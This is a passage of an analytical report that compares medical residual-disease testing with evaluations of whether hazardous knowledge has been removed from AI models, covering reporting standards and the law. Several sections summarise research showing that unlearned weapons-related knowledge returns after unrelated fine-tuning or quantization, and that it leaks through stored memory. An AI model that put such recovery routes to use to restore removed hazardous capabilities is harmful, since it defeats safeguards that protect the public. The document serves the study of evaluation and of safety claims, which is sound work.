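| DYNAMIC-III | 1,002 with stage III colon cancer | For those who tested positive, stronger chemotherapy or usual care | No benefit (ratio of relapse or death rates 1.11) |
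| ALTAIR | Colorectal cancer, positive blood test after treatment | Whether the drug trifluridine/tipiracil delays relapse | No significant benefit (ratio 0.79, p = 0.107) |
| IMvigor011 | 250 with bladder cancer who tested positive after surgery | The drug atezolizumab or placebo | Median survival 32.8 months against 21.1 |

DYNAMIC succeeded by sparing patients treatment. It used two blood tests, four and seven weeks after surgery, so it provides little evidence about long-term monitoring. Five-year results were 1.1 percentage points better in the guided group, with an interval from 5.8 points worse to 8.0 points better.

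In DYNAMIC-III, the amount of tumor DNA strongly predicted relapse. After three years, 78% of patients in the quarter with the least tumor DNA were alive without a relapse, compared with 22% in the quarter with the most. Stronger chemotherapy still made no difference. Koo and colleagues conclude that the test is extraordinarily good at predicting relapse in colorectal cancer, but that nobody has yet proved that using it can prevent relapse.

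IMvigor011 is the clearest success. Doctors tested patients repeatedly for up to a year after surgery, and those who tested positive could enter the comparison. The drug reduced recurrences whether the first positive test came immediately after surgery or months later, according to Dana-Farber's *Blood Test Guides Post-Surgical Immunotherapy for Muscle-Invasive Bladder Cancer* (2025). In ESMO Daily Reporter's *First trial evidence supports minimal residual disease-guided adjuvant immunotherapy in bladder cancer* (2025), Alexander Wyatt, an outside expert, said that repeating the test partly made up for its limited sensitivity.

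Of the 357 patients who stayed negative, 95% were alive without a recurrence at the end of the year of monitoring and 88% a year later. The first figure is high partly because many patients with an early recurrence would have tested positive and left this group. Because the trial randomly assigned only the drug, it shows that treatment helps people who test positive but doesn't compare monitored patients with unmonitored ones.

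### Weights that stay the same

Leftover leukemia grows on its own, but an intact copy of a model's weights doesn't change, so it will have the same residual knowledge in ten years as on the day of release. If a developer repeats the same questions with the same settings, the answers will be the same, apart from small computing differences. When a model chooses its words at random, asking more questions can reveal a rare leak, but the developer could have asked them all on the day of release.

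So the passage of time alone is no reason to retest a fixed model, but changes made by other people are. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens. Anyone with openly released weights can train them further, and customers of some companies can do the same through a fine-tuning service without having the weights. People also compress models to run them on cheaper computers. Most of these people presumably want a better customer-service assistant or a smaller download, and have no interest in what the developer removed.

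### What ordinary changes bring back

Training on an unrelated subject can be enough to bring back removed knowledge. In a small experiment in 2026, a researcher trained six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each treated with a different unlearning method, on school mathematics problems. Scores on WMDP biology rose in all six. One model also gained 30 points on MMLU, the general exam, so the training had probably just repaired a damaged model. Another produced incoherent text, so its score probably rose only because it chose different answer letters more often. That leaves at most four methods for which the rise suggests that knowledge returned.

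The size of the rise varied widely. The model treated with RMU went from 28.1% to 69.5%, which is 92% of the way back to the untreated model's 73.2%. Another gained only 5 points. School mathematics contains no virology, so the training can't have supplied the answers. If it had made the models better at multiple-choice exams, their MMLU scores should have risen too, but they fell in all four of these models.

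A higher score does not always mean a usable answer. The researcher also tried altering the models' internal activity, and read the explanations that two of the models gave when their answers changed from wrong to right. Only 40% of one model's explanations and 47% of the other's supported the answer. The rest contradicted it or were unrelated to it. A smaller check after the mathematics training showed a similar pattern, though the person judging the answers knew which model had produced them.

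By comparison, 63% and 60% of the explanations were sound on questions that the same two models had answered correctly all along. Much of the incoherence therefore came from damage done by unlearning. It would be wrong to conclude that more than half of the recovery was false, or to treat 69.5% as a measure of how much working knowledge had returned.

Hu and colleagues measured written answers from the start. They used three methods to unlearn hazardous material from Zephyr-7B, then trained each resulting model on public text loosely related to the subject but without the answers to the test questions. They removed the answer options from 70 WMDP questions, and a second language model graded the responses.

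| Unlearning method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After training on related text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5.92 | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 5.92 | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 5.92 | 1.00 | 5.08 |

All three models regained most of what they had lost. Hu and colleagues conclude that the methods only suppress the knowledge. The grades may exaggerate the recovery, because answers earned credit for being relevant to the question, and at least some of the unlearned models' answers were barely readable. Training on almost any clear prose might improve such answers. Giving the same training to a model that never knew the material would show how much of the rise came from clearer writing.

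Compression works differently because it adds no text. Storing each weight in 4 bits leaves only 16 possible values, so the developer has to round. If unlearning moved a weight only slightly, the old and new values may round to the same number, which undoes that part of the unlearning. The gentler the unlearning, the more likely this is, but gentler methods also do less damage to the rest of the model. Xu and colleagues list compression among the ways that unlearned information can resurface, but give no figures. Dorna and colleagues rounded unlearned models to 4 bits to score the tests themselves, and their results don't show how much knowledge came back.

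All of this concerns unlearned models. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* kept their scores after training on unrelated text, so a developer who filters has less reason to worry about the effects of training by well-meaning customers.

### A rule with dates in it

In their September 2026 survey, Xu and colleagues try to specify what evidence a removal claim needs if the model may change. They distinguish six kinds. Efficacy is how little of the target's influence remains, specificity is whether neighboring knowledge is intact, and utility is whether the model still performs its intended tasks. Robustness is whether the removal withstands attempts to undo it, persistence is whether it lasts through later changes, and completeness is whether the tests covered every place the information could be.

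Their pass rule combines these. Let V be the remaining influence of the target, Q the model's usefulness and D the unwanted change to everything else. A removal passes if

V(p, a, h) ≤ ε(p), Q(h) ≥ η and D(h) ≤ κ

for every path p by which the information could get out, every kind of access a, and every time h since the removal. The evaluator has to fix the limits ε, η and κ before judging the result, and name the paths, kinds of access and times.

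Suppose a developer names two paths (the model alone and the model with a search tool), two kinds of access (sending messages and fine-tuning) and three times (at release, after the first update and a year later). V must then be measured for all 12 combinations, and the claim fails if any one measurement fails. A missing measurement doesn't count as a failure, but it leaves the claim unsupported. The evaluator can't drop a path that failed to make the claim pass.

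False alarms accumulate over repeated model tests, as they do over quarterly blood tests. If 12 independent tests each have a 5% false alarm rate, a clean model would fail at least one of them 46% of the time. Xu and colleagues ask evaluators to say in advance how they will allow for uncertainty, which could mean stricter thresholds or a confirming test. A confirming test would need new questions or a new training run, because repeating the same test on the same weights would confirm nothing.

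The list of test times must include the moment of removal, but later times are optional. A developer who lists only that moment can satisfy the rule but can't claim that the removal lasts, because a pass covers only the times tested. The rule also lets a developer restore information on purpose, for instance for vetted users, if the policy stated at the start allows it.

By this scheme, the published evidence on later changes is thin. Of the nine studies that Xu and colleagues compare in detail, three receive partial credit for persistence. The original WMDP paper tested a model after further training on the removed cybersecurity material, and Dorna and colleagues retrained and compressed theirs. The third study, on removing a model's ability to use certain tools, reported average performance after successive removals but did not track the earlier removals separately. Xu and colleagues call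 the retraining and compression tests limited substitutes for observing a model in use.

No published study appears to have followed a deployed model after dangerous knowledge was removed from it, testing it at set times as its developer updated it. The closest equivalent to a clinical cohort would be a set of such models with a record of every update. Without one, nobody can say how often routine updates restore that knowledge, or how long it takes.

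### Whether to keep testing a released model

The strongest reason to test again is an update to the weights. The mathematics experiment suggests that a developer can undo most of an unlearning treatment without training on the subject that was removed. In the control runs by Gulati and Wunder, however, a routine update changed the loss on the target records only slightly. A developer can't tell from an update's content whether it will undo the unlearning, and a test costs far less than the training that preceded it.

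A model can also gain access to knowledge while its weights stay the same. Developers now connect models to search tools, files and long-term memory, where a filtered model can read an answer it never learned. Xu and colleagues describe an audit in which researchers planted made-up secrets in an AI assistant's stored conversations and then deleted the original records. The assistant's own summaries still leaked some of the secrets, which a test of the weights would have missed. The leakage score was about 0.2 on both models tested. Rewriting the summaries roughly halved the score, and only removing or blanking out every trace brought it to zero.

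If nobody has changed a model, only a better test can reveal knowledge that earlier tests missed. In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich trained a model to forget Harry Potter, and it passed their tests. Other researchers later tested the same weights by asking about Harry in Russian, or by sampling many answers to each question, and found that the model still contained knowledge about him. A patient's new result may mean that the patient has changed, but this model had not, so the claim that the knowledge was gone had been wrong from the start.

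The case for follow-up is partly a case for testing harder before release. Recovery tests and repeated sampling already exist, and a developer who skips them and promises to monitor instead has only postponed the work. Repeating identical tests on identical weights also wastes money, and a row of clean results may mislead people into thinking that the evidence is growing. But no developer can run a test before someone invents it. It makes sense to retest after a change to the model or its tools, and when a better test appears. A fixed interval is useful mainly as a reminder to check whether either has happened.

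A developer's options after a bad test result depend on who holds the weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restore an earlier version, add a filter or withdraw the model. Follow-up testing in this case resembles the IMvigor011 trial, where a positive test led to a treatment that worked.

Openly released weights are easy to retest. The file is public and fixed, so outsiders can test it as well as the developer can, without asking permission. But the developer can't recall downloaded copies or find every version that people have since trained from them. After a bad result, the developer could correct the claim, take down its own download page, warn the companies that host the model and treat the next model differently. These steps are useful, but none of them removes the knowledge from a copy on someone else's computer. For these models, the most important tests are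 those done before release, including further training of the kind that ordinary users are likely to do.

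## Published claims and reporting rules

Most people who hear that a developer has removed dangerous knowledge from a model did not test the model themselves, so they rely on the report for information about the test. Doctors who receive a report of "no residual disease" are usually in the same position. Hematologists and drug regulators have published detailed rules for reporting residual disease results, but unlearning researchers have only proposed rules for their own reports. The main laws and codes for advanced AI models do not require developers to state what their tests could have missed.

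### What a negative laboratory report includes

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Hematologic Malignancies* (2020), a guidance document for companies that measure residual disease in drug trials, calls a negative result without its limit of detection "not meaningful". A company that applies for approval should submit a data file that lists each result with the sample type, date, test, amount of material tested and test sensitivity. If a company uses several markers or methods for acute myeloid leukemia, it should estimate the risk of false positives and false negatives for each one and for the combination. The guidance is not binding, and a company can choose another approach that satisfies the law.

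For flow cytometry, Tettero and colleagues want the laboratory to specify the limit of detection and the limit of quantification for each measurement, since both depend on how many cells that sample contained. Suppose a laboratory needs 20 abnormal cells to recognize leukemia and plans to examine a million cells, but gets only 200,000. Its limit of detection rises from 0.002% to 0.01%, so a negative result is compatible with five times as much disease. The laboratory should then qualify the result in its report, and do the same if many cells have died in transit or blood has diluted the marrow. When a sample fails the quality criteria, the laboratory should request another in two to four weeks if the patient's situation calls for it.

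Van Galen and colleagues add that European recommendations from 2021 and British ones from 2024 stress the uncertainty of results near the threshold. A reading just below the threshold and a reading of zero may both count as negative, but a repeat test is much more likely to come back positive in the first case.

### "Negative" and "below 0.1%"

With the usual cutoff of 0.1%, a laboratory can report a negative result even when it has found leukemic cells. A patient with 360 leukemic cells among 600,000 (0.06%) is "MRD-negative" even though the laboratory can measure that amount reliably.

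Most large trials give doctors only the word "positive" or "negative", according to Tettero and colleagues. They suggest that a laboratory can also describe leukemia below the cutoff, so that the doctor can follow the patient more closely. *Optimal minimal residual disease threshold in pediatric acute myeloid leukemia*, a retrospective study of children, provides some evidence that this matters. Most patients had levels below 0.1%, and a cutoff of 0.05% separated good from poor outcomes better than 0.1% did. The lower cutoff was still best when the researchers gave sensitivity twice the weight of specificity. A patient with a level of 0.06% would be positive under the lower cutoff but negative under the higher one. The study used one database, so it does not settle the right cutoff for adults or for other treatments.

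Even "undetectable" can mean below a cutoff. *From Time‐Limited Therapy to Treatment‐Free Observation* gives the agreed definition of undetectable disease in chronic lymphocytic leukemia as fewer than one leukemic cell in 10,000. A more sensitive test can therefore detect disease that doctors classify as undetectable.

Calculating a test's limits does not help much if the final label leaves them out. *Refined detection of CD34⁺CD38⁻CD45RA⁺ leukemic stem cells* calculates the limit of quantification for every sample, which is good practice. It counts a sample as positive for leukemic stem cells only if it exceeds both that limit (50 cells) and a cutoff of 0.004%. A patient with 40 such cells in a sample of 500,000 has 0.008%, twice the cutoff, but does not count as positive and is grouped with patients who have none. Reporting the cell count, the limit and the cutoff would distinguish these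 patients.

The 2025 leukemia consensus by Cloos and colleagues replaces a single cutoff with three categories of response. It also recommends especially sensitive sequencing for patients with an FLT3-ITD mutation, after intensive chemotherapy and before a transplant. The experts voted in two rounds and largely agreed on almost all the recommendations. Their agreement is a strong basis for common practice, but it doesn't measure the quality of the evidence.

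### A margin of ten

The FDA advises companies to validate a test at a tenth of the level that separates positive from negative, where this is technically feasible. If it isn't, the company should justify using a less sensitive test.

Without the margin, a test that needs 20 cancer cells for a positive result misses nearly half of the patients who are exactly at the cutoff. With a tenfold margin, the sample from such a patient contains about 200 cancer cells on average, and will almost never contain fewer than 20 by chance.

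FDA's draft *Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma* (2026) applies the same advice to myeloma. Companies that want accelerated approval on the basis of residual disease should use a threshold of at least one cell in 100,000, and the test's sensitivity should generally be ten times better than the threshold. They should also consider the test's limit of blank, limit of detection, limit of quantification and precision. The draft leaves some room for judgment about precision at the threshold. This matters because the standard flow cytometry protocol described by Tartaglione and colleagues detects two cells per million, which is only five times better than the threshold. At the threshold, however, the ten million cells it analyzes would include about 100 cancer cells, enough for a coefficient of variation of 10%.

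The draft also makes it harder to choose a flattering result afterwards. The company has to fix the threshold and the time of the test in advance, and it has to keep patients without a usable result in the denominator. If 60 of 100 patients test negative, 15 test positive and 25 have no usable result, the negative rate is 60%, not the 80% that excluding those 25 would give. This matters because missing results are not always random. A sequencing test can fail because the first sample contained too little cancer or too little DNA, or because blood had diluted it.

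The draft could still change. Commenters want more examples and want the agency to consider covering other blood cancers (Craven, 2026, *Commenters seek clarity, expansion of multiple myeloma accelerated approval draft guidance*). Clinical guidelines have meanwhile become stricter than the draft's minimum. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American alliance of cancer centers, now prefers a sensitivity of one in a million and accepts one in 100,000 as the minimum (OncLive, 2026, *Updated NCCN Guidelines Feature Additional MRD Recommendations in Multiple Myeloma*). A patient with three cancer cells per million would probably test negative at the minimum sensitivity but positive at the preferred one.

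A tenfold margin would be hard to achieve with existing benchmarks. If someone decided that a model becomes worrying when it knows 10% of the answers in hazardous biology, a test with this margin would have to detect knowledge of 1%. That would take about 36,000 four-option questions, by the same calculation that gave 5.3% for the 1,273 WMDP biology questions. There is also no agreed level of knowledge at which a model becomes dangerous, so developers have nothing to set the margin against.

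### How developers and researchers word their claims

Some releases that look like removal only restrict access to the knowledge. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is generally available, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic does not claim that Fable lacks the knowledge, so the relevant tests are attempts to get past the safeguards, not attempts to recover knowledge from the weights.

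A model card, the document that developers publish with a model, can mention filtering without claiming that it worked. OpenAI's card for its openly released gpt-oss models (August 2025) states that the company reused filters from an earlier model to keep out hazardous biosecurity material, but it does not estimate how much knowledge they kept out. OpenAI instead trained the larger model further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and reported that the result stayed below the company's own threshold for high risk. The card assumes a technically skilled attacker with strong training infrastructure and a lot of computing power. OpenAI's claim is about what the model could be made to do, so its truth does not depend on showing that the filters removed anything. That may well make it more useful than a claim about filtering when deciding whether to release a model's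 weights.

Anthropic's post on GRAM, a method that uses removable modules, claims that deleting a module removed a capability "about as effectively as never having trained on that data at all". This wording compares the result with a model trained on filtered data, so readers don't have to assume that no knowledge remains. The post also reports that GRAM resisted recovery about as well as filtering when an attacker trained the model on "a small amount of malicious data". It doesn't specify the amount, which the technical work by Roland and colleagues gives as about 500,000 tokens. The post does state that nobody has tested GRAM at the scale of leading models or on practical tasks, and that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

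A paper from November 2026 contains both a strong claim and a clear statement of its limits. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, present an unlearning method called PINT. PINT changes the model so that, on the text it should forget, the last hidden state reveals as little as possible about the token that comes next. The researchers measure the connection between the two with a statistic called HSIC, which is zero only if they are independent, and they prove that

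EM − EM⊥ ≤ C × √HSIC

EM is the share of tokens in the forgotten text that the model predicts correctly from the text before them. EM⊥ is the share it would get right by chance, about 1% on TOFU. C measures how complex the model's predictions are as a function of the hidden state. The researchers can compute all these quantities for a finished model, so they can give an upper bound on how much of the forgotten text it still predicts.

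This bound is closer to a stated limit than what most unlearning papers give. It applies to exact tokens when the model is given the original text before them, and only to the model in its current state. A model could satisfy the bound and still answer a reworded question or relearn the material quickly.

The researchers also compared PINT with six other unlearning methods, using about 2,400 combinations of settings in all. In one experiment, they taught a model the occupations and university majors of 1,024 invented people, then made it forget the occupations of 256 of them. The model's accuracy on those 256 people's majors fell from 99% to 19% with RMU but only to 97% with PINT. This test is much more sensitive to damage to related knowledge than a general exam, because the forgotten and retained facts concern the same people.

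The paper's largest test on hazardous knowledge used Llama-3-70B. PINT lowered the model's score on the WMDP computer security questions from 53.0% to 27.6%, with a spread of 0.9 points over three runs, while its MMLU score fell by only 0.2 points. The paper describes 27.6% as close to random guessing. The calculation for a model that guesses gives a limit of blank of 26.6% and a limit of detection of 28.2% for this section, so the average score falls between them. That score might reflect a little remaining knowledge or only test-taking skill. The spread over three runs can't show which, because all three models answered the same questions and could have used the same clues.

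The abstract describes PINT as the only method that made "Gaussian poisons", random noise that researchers add to the training data, undetectable while keeping the model nearly as useful as before. "Undetectable" here means that one statistical test could no longer find a trace of the noise. Shkabrii and colleagues also trained a linear probe on ordinary text to imitate an attacker who has the weights but not the forgotten data. The probe recovered fewer forgotten tokens from PINT than from any other method. The main text reports no recovery test. In their ethics statement, the researchers advise combining unlearning with careful data selection and access control, and they rightly caution that passing current benchmarks "does not prove that the information can never be recovered", a caveat the abstract omits.

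| Claim | Target | Main tests | Comparison | Uncertainty | Attacker's budget | Gap the researchers name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, filtering | Information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Multiple-choice questions | Unfiltered model | 0.4 points on each score | None | Further training; information in the prompt |
| Anthropic, GRAM post | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, a rare programming language | Next-token prediction; recovery test | Filtered models | None | "A small amount" of data | Leading models; practical tasks |
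| Shkabrii and colleagues, PINT | Eight benchmark settings | Benchmarks; internal probe | Retrained model, or a known target such as guessing | Variation over three runs in several tests | None | Information may still be recoverable |

Chen and colleagues' claim of a 33% reduction relative to chance is the most modest in the table and the easiest to check. None of the three specifies how much hazardous knowledge a model could keep and still get the same scores. *Deep Ignorance* is clearer than any of them about the attacker's budget because it gives the number of both training steps and tokens.

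### Proposals for stating a claim

The survey *Generative Model Unlearning* sets three conditions for a valid claim. The first is coverage, which means that the tests include the different ways someone might reach the forgotten material, as well as the knowledge the model should keep. The English-only tests of the Harry Potter model did not meet this condition. The second is alignment, which means that the score measures what it is supposed to measure. Scores based on word overlap can fail this condition. The third is resolution, which in the survey means that the evaluation separates general damage from damage to knowledge close to the target. An overall MMLU score cannot separate the two.

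The survey matches each kind of failure with the evidence needed to reveal it. To rule out recovery, evaluators should search for effective prompts, train the model lightly and connect it to outside documents. A claim can't be audited if readers can't trace its scores to a stated target, method and cost. The survey also treats filters and similar controls around a model as access control unless attempts to recover the knowledge fail, which would correctly classify a release like Fable.

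But a test can meet all three conditions and still be too weak to detect a small amount of remaining knowledge. A model that knows 25 answers in WMDP biology would usually pass, however well the questions covered the subject. "Resolution" here does not mean a limit of detection, although it sounds like one. Other proposals deal with different parts of a claim. Feng and colleagues want evaluators to disclose how much information a test could have added, Qi and colleagues want developers to claim protection only against the attacks they tried, and Xu and colleagues attach dates and kinds of access to the claim.

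It is reasonable to object that adding a detection limit could mislead readers. If a developer reports that a biology test can detect a model that knows 5.3% of the answers, the figure looks as well defined as two cancer cells per million, but it has no agreed unit. Someone might compare it with 4.2% for computer security and conclude that the second test gives better protection. A developer could also choose whichever test has the most impressive limit. The 5.3% is also based on a hypothetical model that guesses every answer independently.

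If a report leaves out the detection limit, many readers will take "none found" to mean "none there". In hematology, which has faced a similar problem, the FDA accepts any testing technology that the company specifies and validates in advance, and wants the sensitivity next to each result. Guidelines also ask laboratories that test for acute myeloid leukemia to report limits, even though they still lack the common scale that exists for chronic myeloid leukemia. Similarly, a limit for one named AI test, answer format and scoring rule can be correct even if nobody can convert it into the limit of another test.

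This reply works only if someone has measured the limit of detection. A leukemia laboratory can measure it with diluted marrow, but researchers have not done the equivalent for WMDP. For now, a developer could state that the limit is unknown, and report the number of questions and the score of a comparable model that never learned the material. Readers would be less likely to misread this than a percentage, though it would look less impressive.

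### What the law requires

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act, which has binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models. The code lists filtering of training data as one possible safety measure. Under the code, such measures should withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, given how the company releases the model. Companies that sign have to leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that their tests failed to reveal what a model can do. This margin is the nearest equivalent to the FDA's margin of ten, but the code does not set its size or require a limit of detection.

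After releasing a model, companies that sign the code must gather information about how it performs in use, report serious incidents, and update their risk report to the EU's AI Office if they have reason to think the report's conclusions no longer hold. None of these duties specifically requires them to retest for knowledge they have removed.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it every year. They must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and normally report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law sets no detection limits and no schedule for retesting a released model.

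New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. These duties don't cover detection limits or regular retesting. Incident reports come only after something has gone wrong, whereas serial monitoring in medicine is meant to find a relapse before the patient falls ill.

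The provision of SB 53 most relevant to removal claims forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, with an exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that announced weapons knowledge was gone, based on a test too weak to detect it, could have trouble showing that the statement was reasonable. Reporting what the test could have missed would make it easier to show this.
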